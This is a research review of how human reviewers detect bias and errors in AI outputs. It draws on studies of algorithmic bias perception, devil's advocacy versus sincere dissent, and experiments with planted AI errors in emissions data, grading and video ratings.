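Celiktutan and colleagues measured perceived bias, so the algorithm label could have made participants better at detecting real bias or only more willing to call a decision biased. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to compare each participant's judgment with the actual racial gap in the ratings. The label would have improved discernment if it made people see more bias only in ratings that were in fact biased, but it would have made them more suspicious if it had the same effect on ratings by people who had treated all hosts alike.

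The correction experiment only partly answers this question. In an invented example, half of the participants rate white hosts one point higher than Black hosts with equally good listings, and the other half treat them alike, so the average gap is half a point. Everyone then raises their ratings of Black hosts by half a point, and the average gap disappears. But the participants who were fair at the start now favour Black hosts by half a point, and the others still favour white hosts by the same amount. On average, individual participants are as far from equal treatment as before. A group's ratings can therefore become less biased overall even if its members correct them indiscriminately.

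Other research gives reason to doubt that perceived bias closely tracks real bias. *Artificial fairness?* reports an experiment with more than 600 people on police decisions made with an algorithm or by a human. Participants considered the two about equally unbiased, but they considered a decision less biased if it turned out well, even though luck can affect the outcome of both fair and biased decisions. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. (The paper prints averages that are much further apart, but they are inconsistent with its test statistic.) A reviewer who judges the same way will look hardest at decisions that ended badly and may miss unfairness in those that ended well.

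Outsiders also overlook some biases. In *Social bias blind spots*, people judged outcomes that were statistically skewed in different ways, such as by over-representing one group. They appeared to tolerate a skew towards attractive people because they had failed to notice it. Celiktutan and colleagues' participants did see attractiveness bias in an algorithm's ratings, but the researchers had told them beforehand that it might be there. Reviewers told simply to look for "bias" may find only the kinds that already come to mind. Asking them to check for bias by attractiveness, age or race is more specific, and closer to what those participants were told.

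Even a reviewer who notices an AI's discrimination may not object to it strongly. The title of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* states that paper's main finding. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson's *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (2022) seems to point the other way. In its four studies, with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same discriminatory thing. The work is a conference poster, and its abstract acknowledges that it contradicts earlier research. One paper measured outrage and the other perceived motive, so both findings could be true, but together they make it hard to predict whether reviewers would treat an AI's discrimination as more or less serious than a manager's.

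### Reviewers who see the output as partly their own

The algorithms in these experiments had learned from the participants' choices, but participants still judged them no more leniently than they would a stranger. Morewedge says people externalise the bias by blaming the algorithm for something it learned from them.

People who work with an AI model on a document may see the result as their own. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD Defence Begum Celiktutan* (2025) summarises a further project in which people believed that they contributed more than others did when working with generative AI. This led them to judge their own use of it as more acceptable than other people's. A recruiter who has written the prompt and adjusted the criteria for an AI's shortlist may likewise see the shortlist as largely her work. If so, she may defend it by pointing to her intentions, as the panel organiser did,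 and lose the advantage of judging somebody else's decisions. The project concerned credit and acceptability, so it is a guess that she would also see less bias in the shortlist.

Choosing a reviewer by confidence has a similar problem. *Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015) describes a tool for measuring a person's blind spot and reports that people who believed they were less biased than their peers were worse at judging whether advice was useful. Celiktutan and colleagues found that the people most susceptible to the blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in an algorithm than in themselves. Someone who is quick to call an AI biased and sure of their own fairness may therefore be a poor judge of whether to accept its advice.

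### People overseeing a biased system

In the experiments so far, people learned which bias to look for before they judged decisions, a warning that overseers at work usually don't get. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports a hiring experiment in which participants could edit the scores from a biased decision-support system. They relied on it much as people rely on a system that makes unsystematic errors. The study found evidence of automation bias and of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's stereotypes about the person concerned.

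Participants who did not notice the bias still edited scores, but as if the system were merely unreliable. Their edits may help some applicants, but a reviewer who corrects a score because it looks odd has no reason to report that the system is unfair, and the system will treat the next group of applicants the same way. A company that counts only corrected scores could not tell whether its reviewers had recognised the bias.

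Participants with more positive attitudes towards the people under assessment seemed more likely to notice the bias, and they corrected it more. This is a serious problem for the idea that an outside reviewer will see what the system's users miss, because an outsider who shares the system's bias can judge it by its results and still think the results are right. Choosing reviewers for their views would not be a reliable solution, since attitudes explained only part of the difference and reviewers with positive attitudes might also see bias in fair scores.

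Reviewers' judgments may also change as they use the system. In the first experiment of *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, about 200 people selected traits for men and women, first by themselves and then with a simulated AI. The researchers divided them into four groups and gave each group's AI a different pattern of bias. All four groups began with a similar preference for stereotypical traits, but their choices diverged according to the AI's pattern once it was involved. The effect was large (a partial η² of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1). As the paper's title indicates, the influence could reverse a stereotype as well as amplify it. The participants were not told to check the AI's output, so the result suggests a risk for human oversight but does not test it directly.

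People may not realise that a biased algorithm is influencing them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms, then estimated how much each had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence 0.57 standard deviations higher than the biased one's, but the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Asking reviewers whether an AI has affected their judgment is therefore an unreliable check. Having them score a sample of cases before they see the AI's scores would at least record their judgment without it.

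## Appointed devil's advocates and sincere dissenters in human groups

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces the devil's advocate to 1587, when the Catholic Church began to explore everything negative about each candidate for sainthood. The advocate might argue that all of the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. Management researchers have studied similar methods since 1969. Their experiments are relevant here because they compared groups that had to attack a plan with groups that did not. Research on people who review AI outputs still lacks that comparison.

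### Two ways to organise a disagreement

In devil's advocacy, a group splits in two. One half develops a recommendation and states the assumptions and evidence behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with the recommendation, but doesn't have to propose an alternative. The first half then revises the recommendation to meet the objections, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept the result.

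Dialectical inquiry starts the same way, but the second half of the group builds a rival plan. Its members identify the assumptions behind the original recommendation, replace them with plausible opposite assumptions, and work out what the company should do if those were true. The two halves then debate, agree on which assumptions they believe, and write a joint recommendation based on them.

If the plan were to sell cargo bikes in Spain, a devil's advocate might attack the evidence that demand will grow. In dialectical inquiry, the second half might assume that demand will stay flat and recommend renting a few bikes to delivery firms instead. Cosier, a management researcher, considers this need for an alternative a fundamental difference between the methods. He suggests that groups might benefit from examining their assumptions without having to propose an alternative. Adversarial review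 of an AI output is closer to devil's advocacy, since the reviewer only has to find faults.

### Whether the groups decided better

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking, in which members talk until they reach a decision they all accept. Groups analysed a business case, and judges rated their recommendations and the assumptions they identified. Both conflict methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

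Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attribute the result to how well the groups used their members' abilities. Groups that used either conflict method produced significantly better work than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This is a fairly weak test, because a group could pass it by adopting its best member's plan.

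A rating of the final plan reflects both the faults that critics removed and the sound ideas they persuaded the group to drop. This makes it a reasonable test of the whole procedure, and less likely to mislead than a count of objections. But it can't be separated into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the groups became more discerning or just more cautious.

Follow-up studies have reached different conclusions about which conflict method is better and how people feel about them. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of a written case. Groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than the others, which the researchers took as a sign of better long-term planning. But higher spending is not always wiser, and each method was tested with only four groups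 of students and two groups of managers. Participants were also more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 finding, and reportedly found the debates exhilarating. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence that the loss of satisfaction depends on the task.

*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two conflict methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. This time the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. The 1986 ranking of the two methods therefore looks less secure than their shared advantage over consensus.

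Charles Schwenk published two meta-analyses of the earlier research. The first, *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), tried to resolve the dispute between supporters of the two methods. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the second, from 1990, as finding that individuals who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude that past research favours both methods over "expert-based" approaches, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation without any organised conflict.

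That comparison is closer to AI review than the one with consensus-seeking. A manager who reads a chatbot's market analysis has something like an expert's report and has to decide whether to add a critic.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that had appeared since 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. This is possibly because most of the experiments used students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers and had somebody in charge. Fjermestad also found that results depended on whether people took an active part in the argument or received it passively. The field studies are more realistic, but the experiments are better evidence that the method itself makes a difference, because a company that tries a new method on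 one decision can't know how it would have decided otherwise.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, partly closed this gap by studying middle managers in a laboratory over a longer period. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, cite that study among the evidence that devil's advocacy makes groups re-evaluate their thinking more often and reach better decisions.

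Devil's advocacy may also help by bringing out facts that people have kept to themselves. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each team member a unique clue, so that the team could find the best option only by combining the clues. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely. They also had more personal friction (affective conflict), which could make the decision harder to carry out. The researchers recommend the method only for teams already used to criticising ideas constructively, and warn that its benefit may shrink when the decisive information is harder to uncover.

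### Nemeth's experiments on sincerity

The critics in these studies were assigned to argue against a plan. Nemeth doubted that assigned criticism could replace authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. She and her students ran two experiments that kept the arguments the same and varied only the reason for making them.

In the first, four people sat at a table behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They read about a personal injury case and chose how much compensation to award for pain and suffering from eight ranges, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Everyone began below $150,000, as the researchers had expected from a pilot test. Each participant saw pre-programmed messages that appeared to come from the other three people. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well,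 sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of the case or the discussion. They also recorded whether the thoughts supported the participant's position or considered both sides. According to Spirituality & Health, people who had faced an authentic dissenter generally produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than those with the authentic dissenter.

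One possible reason people ignored the devil's advocate is that they assumed she didn't mean what she said. The second experiment tested this with four conditions. In each, participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the experimenter, who typed the same script every time.

| Condition | What participants knew of the dissenter's own view | Had the experimenter assigned her the role? |
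|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissenter | She believed what she argued | No |
| Devil's advocate, consistent | She believed what she argued | Yes |
| Devil's advocate, inconsistent | She believed the opposite | Yes |
| Devil's advocate, unknown | Nothing | Yes |

The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure, even though one of them openly believed the position the experimenter had appointed her to argue.

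Both experiments are good tests of sincerity because the scripts rule out the possibility that authentic dissenters simply argued better. They are weaker tests of decision quality because there was no correct amount of compensation, so participants who considered both sides were not necessarily closer to the truth. If the low award was reasonable, balanced thinking could have led them away from it. Every group in the second experiment had a dissenter, so the comparison shows that authentic dissent was better than role-play but not that role-play was useless.

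The experiments also measured the effect on the people listening. In adversarial review, the critic must first find the faults, which a critic following a script doesn't have to do. If a reviewer told to attack the cargo-bike report discovers that its market-size figure covers all of Europe, the board can check the source, and it should make little difference why he looked. Why he objects is more likely to matter when he raises a matter of judgment, such as whether the company is underestimating its competitors. Nemeth's experiments are mainly relevant to this second kind of objection.

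### Why people might discount an appointed critic

Nemeth's explanation is that listeners know a role-player is acting, even when the words match the speaker's beliefs. They also can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they have less reason to engage with the arguments. A sincere dissenter who persists against a majority shows conviction and courage, which makes the others consider that they may be wrong. Nemeth adds that sincere dissent can broaden the others' thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken.

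She arrived at this account after seeing the results, and neither experiment tested it separately. In the second experiment, a sincere devil's advocate did no better than an insincere one, so insincerity can't be the whole cause. Being appointed seems to be the problem. But participants may also have treated the assigned criticism as part of the experimenter's procedure, something to sit through rather than answer. Employees who know that company policy requires a critic may or may not react similarly.

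The more worrying claim is that an appointed critic strengthens the majority's belief. People who have heard objections and dismissed them may feel that their plan has passed a test. Mercier similarly suggests that people become more convinced when nobody answers their counterarguments. A board that hears a half-hearted attack on an AI's report could trust the report more than if it had heard no attack at all. Nemeth believes that devil's advocates have this effect, but the difference she reports is between people who faced a devil's advocate and people who faced an authentic dissenter. That is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who faced no dissent.

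### Later comparisons of the two kinds of dissent

Other researchers, using live discussions instead of scripts, also found that real disagreement works better. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members had individually preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Having a member who really disagreed did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. Confidence seemed to be an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because people who are sure of a choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

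This study is a useful addition to Nemeth's work because the participants had jobs and the outcome was their search for contrary evidence, which a reviewer of AI output also has to look for. The design is somewhat less controlled, since members who truly disagree may also offer different arguments than appointed devil's advocates do.

Sincere and appointed dissent can work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) used a similar design to study escalation, the tendency to put more money into a losing course of action. Over several decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate. The role may have given members who already disagreed a reason to keep speaking. But less escalation does not always mean a better decision, because staying with a losing investment is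 sometimes right.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues provide better evidence on correctness. They used hidden-profile problems like Waddell's, where one answer is best. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand solved more of these problems than groups whose members agreed, and did better still when one of the dissenters favoured the correct answer. It made no difference whether one member disagreed or all of them did. Dissent helped mainly because groups discussed the problem more intensely, and also because their discussion was less one-sided. This supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful without being right. But because the study compared groups that disagreed with groups that agreed, the claim that authentic dissenters lead groups to more correct answers than appointed ones is still an inference from separate experiments.

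The studies that favour devil's advocates and those that favour authentic dissenters are compatible, because they use different baselines. Waddell and colleagues compared devil's advocacy with free discussion, and the 1986 experiment compared it with consensus-seeking, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared it with real disagreement. Together, the studies suggest that an appointed critic is usually better than none but not as good as someone who sincerely disagrees.

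A company can't order an employee to disagree sincerely, but it can choose a reviewer who already has doubts. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge or perspectives, who are more likely to disagree for reasons of their own.

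Choosing reviewers for their doubts has a risk that these experiments did not measure. A colleague who distrusts every chatbot is a sincere dissenter, but he would object to good and bad reports alike. A colleague who has no strong view of AI but doubts the plan to sell bikes in Spain has reasons that concern the report itself.

### What the role costs the critic

According to the extract in Business Standard, an appointed devil's advocate also has little to gain from a vigorous attack and so often fails to make one. The exercise then becomes a formality. In Nemeth's experiments, scripts made the devil's advocate argue exactly as hard as the sincere dissenter, so the difference between the two could be larger in workplaces than in the laboratory.

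Arguing against colleagues can also be unpleasant. Chiang and colleagues cite Jamieson, Valdesolo and Peters (2014) to show that people playing devil's advocate may feel a threat to their self-esteem and sense of belonging, because they worry about whether the group will accept them. This is one reason Chiang and colleagues gave the role to an AI model. This worry may also explain some of the weak attacks, since a critic who wants to be liked has a reason to give way early.

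A person who criticises an AI's report can face much the same social risk as a dissenter in a group without AI. The AI has no feelings to hurt and no vote at the next meeting, but a colleague may regard the report as largely her own work, and the reviewer is then in practice criticising her.

### Considering the opposite alone

Most people who check an AI's answer work alone, so there is no majority to persuade and no one to discount the critic. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a version of assigned opposition for individuals. They proposed that several biases share one cause, people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, which Francis Bacon had noticed centuries earlier.

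Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find fault only with the studies they dislike. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if exactly the same methods had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The second experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where the usual mistake is to ask questions that can only confirm it.

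In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did. It also worked without an explicit instruction, when the materials made the opposite possibility more obvious. The comparison helps to rule out the possibility that participants were just trying to please the researchers, because an instruction to be unbiased makes the desired behaviour at least as plain. More likely, people who already believe they are fair don't know what to do differently when asked to be fair, while the question about opposite results gives them a specific task.

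This method can be used directly to review an AI's output. A manager who likes the recommendation to enter the Spanish market can ask whether she would accept the same growth forecast, from the same source, if the report had advised against going ahead. Unlike an order to attack the report, this question does not imply that something is wrong, so it might raise fewer false alarms. That advantage is a guess, because Lord and colleagues studied how balanced people's judgments were, not how well they detected errors.

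Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the same idea to anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it. In a real-world setting, they found that experts were less influenced by an anchor after listing arguments against it. A second study found that the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, so thinking of objections offset the anchor's effect but did not remove it. An AI's market-size figure is an anchor for anyone who reads it before making an estimate, and a reviewer could list reasons why it might be too high. If the figure is right, however, this could make the reviewer's estimate less accurate.

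Nemeth herself approves of one demanding form of this practice. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment company where staff who have researched a stock and decided to buy it must write a memo on why that decision is wrong. They spend several days on the memo and then answer questions about it. She calls the result "like a clone of authentic dissent", because the writers begin to see the disadvantages as well as the advantages.

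Her praise for the memo seems at odds with her finding that appointed critics did not have the effects of sincere ones, but both could be right. The finding comes from an experiment, while the company's practice is an anecdote. In the experiments, participants only had to respond to other people's arguments, whereas the memo's writer has to find the objections, support them and defend them under questioning. Similarly, a reviewer who spends a day building the case against an AI's report may change her own mind more than she changes the minds of colleagues who know it was her job to object.

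## Reviewers facing planted errors in an AI's work

The critics in the previous section mostly attacked plans and opinions for which nobody could say exactly what was wrong. Researchers who plant errors in an AI's work know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject sound work. Recent experiments have done this with crowdworkers checking emissions data, teachers checking a grade and experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The crowdworker study also measured many participants' attitudes to AI beforehand, so we can check whether sceptics catch more errors.

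### Checking an AI's figures against company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a claim above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Scope 3 emissions are indirect emissions from sources such as business travel. Participants could accept the figure or flag it as incorrect, and the rules for a valid figure stayed on the screen. The researchers had written the claims themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

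The scores come from the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. Beck and colleagues found in a 2025 preprint that reviewers' success depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Figure shown to participants | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Real number from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
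| Number that broke the rules for a valid figure | 31% |
| Correct number that looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the claim with the table. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, which require, for example, that a figure cover the whole company. Most participants missed the third kind even with the rules in front of them. The Europe-wide market-size figure in the cargo-bike report is an error of this kind.

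The last row refers to a single table, from BlackBerry. There are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and people who did not know this rejected a correct figure. Extra suspicion would only have made this false alarm more common. It might have helped people catch the rule-breaking figures by sending them back to the rules, but those who did not understand the rules would still have been guessing.

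### What extra work, early errors and a bonus changed

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task, including how much work it took to flag an error. Half of the participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues present this as a warning in the abstracts of both versions of the paper, and in the preprint's abstract they go further and say that requiring corrections reduced engagement.

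The preprint's results are less negative than its abstract. People who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy can stay level only if the false-alarm rate falls by about a third more than the miss rate rises. The extra work therefore seems to have raised people's threshold for flagging any figure. False alarms may have fallen because someone who doubts a correct figure has to look for a better one and cannot find it.

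This matters for adversarial review because companies often want objections in writing. A reviewer who has to document every fault may drop his weakest objections, but he may also drop real errors that he can't fully prove. If accuracy really was unchanged in the experiment, the requirement did more harm than good for any setting where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that flagging a figure creates no extra work for the person judging it.

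The researchers also varied the AI's early performance, making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each figure afresh. The preprint describes no feedback on their answers, so many may also never have realised how many of the early figures were wrong. They were at least paying attention, since they spent an average of 71 seconds on each early table and 48 seconds on each later one. Three correct figures are also far too few to show whether reviewers become less suspicious after fifty.

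In the last manipulation, half the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 everyone earned for the task. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best at a task that was too hard for them. The bonus also rewarded accuracy, so it gave people no reason to lean towards flagging. Paying people for each error they found would be closer to an adversarial assignment, but nobody tested that here, and it would probably produce more false alarms.

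Extra time did not clearly help either. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds). In the regression, people who took longer overall caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy, however, was close to zero.

### Whether sceptics catch more errors

A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Because the survey came first, the task can't have caused the attitudes.

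This is the experiment's most encouraging result for adversarial review, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the researchers knew the attitudes of only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. They had surveyed 3,187 people, but only 39% came back for the task, so they filled the remaining places with people who had not taken the survey. It is clear from the published abstract, but not from the preprint's, that only some participants answered the survey. Those who had not answered it performed much like the people who favoured AI. If they are typical, a company that picks reviewers without asking about their attitudes will usually get people who accept too much of the AI's work.

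The more serious weakness is that the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. The preprint reports this, but neither abstract mentions it. The sceptics did better partly because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours anyone who readily flags errors.

In an invented example, a sceptic catches 75% of errors and rejects 40% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 32%. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 69% of the time and the enthusiast 66%. When only one figure in ten is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to about 62% and the enthusiast's rises to 68%, although neither person's ability to tell correct figures from wrong ones has changed. The real sceptics may have been better at telling them apart, as well as more willing to reject figures, but their higher accuracy does not establish that they were better at it.

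### Teachers who left a harsh grade standing

In the crowdworker study, people who distrusted AI checked it more successfully. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), the grading experiment described earlier, found a less encouraging result among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the work's five elements were correct. The score was too harsh for some pieces, which had four correct elements and deserved an 8, and too generous for others, which had one and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

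The checklist made the right grade easy to work out, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the remaining errors. When the score was too harsh, teachers' grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the score, and by about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. The 22% mentioned earlier comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points for this difference. The simple difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

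The label made no significant difference to how teachers graded when the score was too generous. Whoever had supposedly given the score, their grades were still 1.8 to 1.9 points from the right one, so they left more of the generous error in place than of the harsh one. The estimate for the label is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) that includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, in a model that combined both situations, the label mattered significantly more when the score was harsh.

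Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, so a strict machine might seem rigorous and a generous one might seem to have missed something. After grading, teachers rated the ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility of whoever had given the score, and their own understanding of the reasons for it. In the researchers' analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100% because they come from separate analyses and the ratings overlap.

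The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teachers rated the AI after they had chosen a grade, so those who left its score alone might have rated it as competent to justify that choice. The ratings also don't fit the explanation well. Teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague in both situations, though the difference was smaller when the score was harsh. If teachers correct a score more when they think the scorer is less able, they should have corrected the AI's harsh score more than the colleague's.

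In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The teachers were unenthusiastic about AI grading, with an average willingness of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. But this average describes teachers as a group, and contradicting Beck and colleagues would require comparing more and less distrustful teachers. The paper comes closest to that comparison in its analysis of generous scores, where teachers who thought less of the grader tended to correct the score more. Both studies can therefore be right, because a group can distrust AI on average and still defer to it, while its most distrustful members defer least.

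The extra deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give little reason to think that the most technically skilled staff make the best overseers.

The experiment could not measure false alarms, because every AI score in it was wrong. Teachers who changed the AI's harsh scores less often might also have left more correct scores alone. The experiment does suggest a risk that many people told to be sceptical will take that as an order to be strict. A recruiter told to be sceptical of an AI's shortlist may look for weak candidates on it and forget the strong ones the AI rejected. An instruction to look for errors in both directions would be safer, though this is a guess from one study of grading.

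### Experts who doubted the AI and kept their own score

A smaller experiment measured how often people with teaching experience caught errors and raised false alarms. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. Twelve raters recruited from universities in Taiwan watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The analysis uses 26 of these planted errors and 80 scores that were close to the reference answer.

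The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72, so the raters could tell good scores from bad ones but were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 61% of the errors if they had been willing to disagree with 20% of the correct scores. An adversarial instruction could plausibly make raters object more readily in this way without making them better at telling good scores from bad ones.

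Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters objected to 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also objected more often to excessive praise (51%) than to excessive criticism (40%). This resembles the Greek teachers' deference to a harsh AI, but the study included only nine errors of praise and 17 of criticism, and had no comparison with scores labelled as a human's.

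Raters rarely changed their own scores, even when they objected to the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues describe this as recognising a problem without acting on it, but keeping one's score is often the right response. The raters had scored each video before they saw the AI's opinion, so those who thought the AI was wrong had little reason to change their scores. They moved towards the false score in only about 11 of the 312 ratings with planted errors, or 17% of the revisions they made to those ratings.

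A record of final scores would not show which AI outputs the reviewers distrusted. A company that wants to find faults in its AI system should ask reviewers to record their objections separately, even when the objections don't change the score.

Scoring the videos first probably made the raters' task easier, because they could compare the AI's score with their own. The crowdworkers and teachers saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it does not show how much scoring first helped.

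The correct answers were also less certain than in the emissions study. The raters agreed with each other only moderately before they saw the AI's scores, and one researcher set the reference scores after reading both the raters' and the AI's comments. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion. The researchers did remove planted errors that raters could not have checked from the video.

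Lack of knowledge limited these reviewers too. One biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI system noticed the mistake. Telling those raters to attack the video's content might have led them to look up the process, but they would not have identified the wrong step through suspicion alone.

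Every rater received the warning that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", a mild instruction to be sceptical. They still missed more than half of the planted errors. They might have missed even more without the warning, but the study provides no estimate of its effect because every rater received it.

### Scepticism as a disposition and as an instruction

Beck and colleagues measured how sceptical of AI people already were, which is evidence about whom to choose as a reviewer. It is much weaker evidence about what to tell the reviewer, because people who distrust AI may differ in other ways. They might read more carefully in general or be less willing to accept any claim, and an enthusiast told to be sceptical for one task would not acquire those habits.

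The instruction could also work better than a dislike of AI. Someone who dislikes AI has a reason to reject its work but no plan for checking it. An instruction can supply a plan, as in the earlier experiment where asking people to consider the opposite worked better than asking them to be fair.

Auditors have argued for years about what kind of scepticism their work requires. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compare two positions. Under *neutrality*, an auditor neither believes nor disbelieves what a client's managers say. Under *presumptive doubt*, the auditor assumes some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise. Standard review resembles neutrality, and adversarial review resembles presumptive doubt, except that the reviewer assumes error instead of dishonesty.

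A neutral reviewer of the cargo-bike report would accept its growth forecast if the source looked sound and nothing contradicted it. A reviewer with presumptive doubt would treat the forecast as wrong until he found independent support. He would catch more unsupported forecasts but also delay correct ones that have no second source.

Quadackers and colleagues investigated which position better describes auditors' sceptical judgments. According to a summary by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, an auditor's place on a scale of presumptive doubt was the better predictor. It is almost true by definition that doubtful auditors make more sceptical judgments. The result doesn't show that those judgments were correct more often, because an auditor who suspects every client will also make highly sceptical judgments about honest ones.

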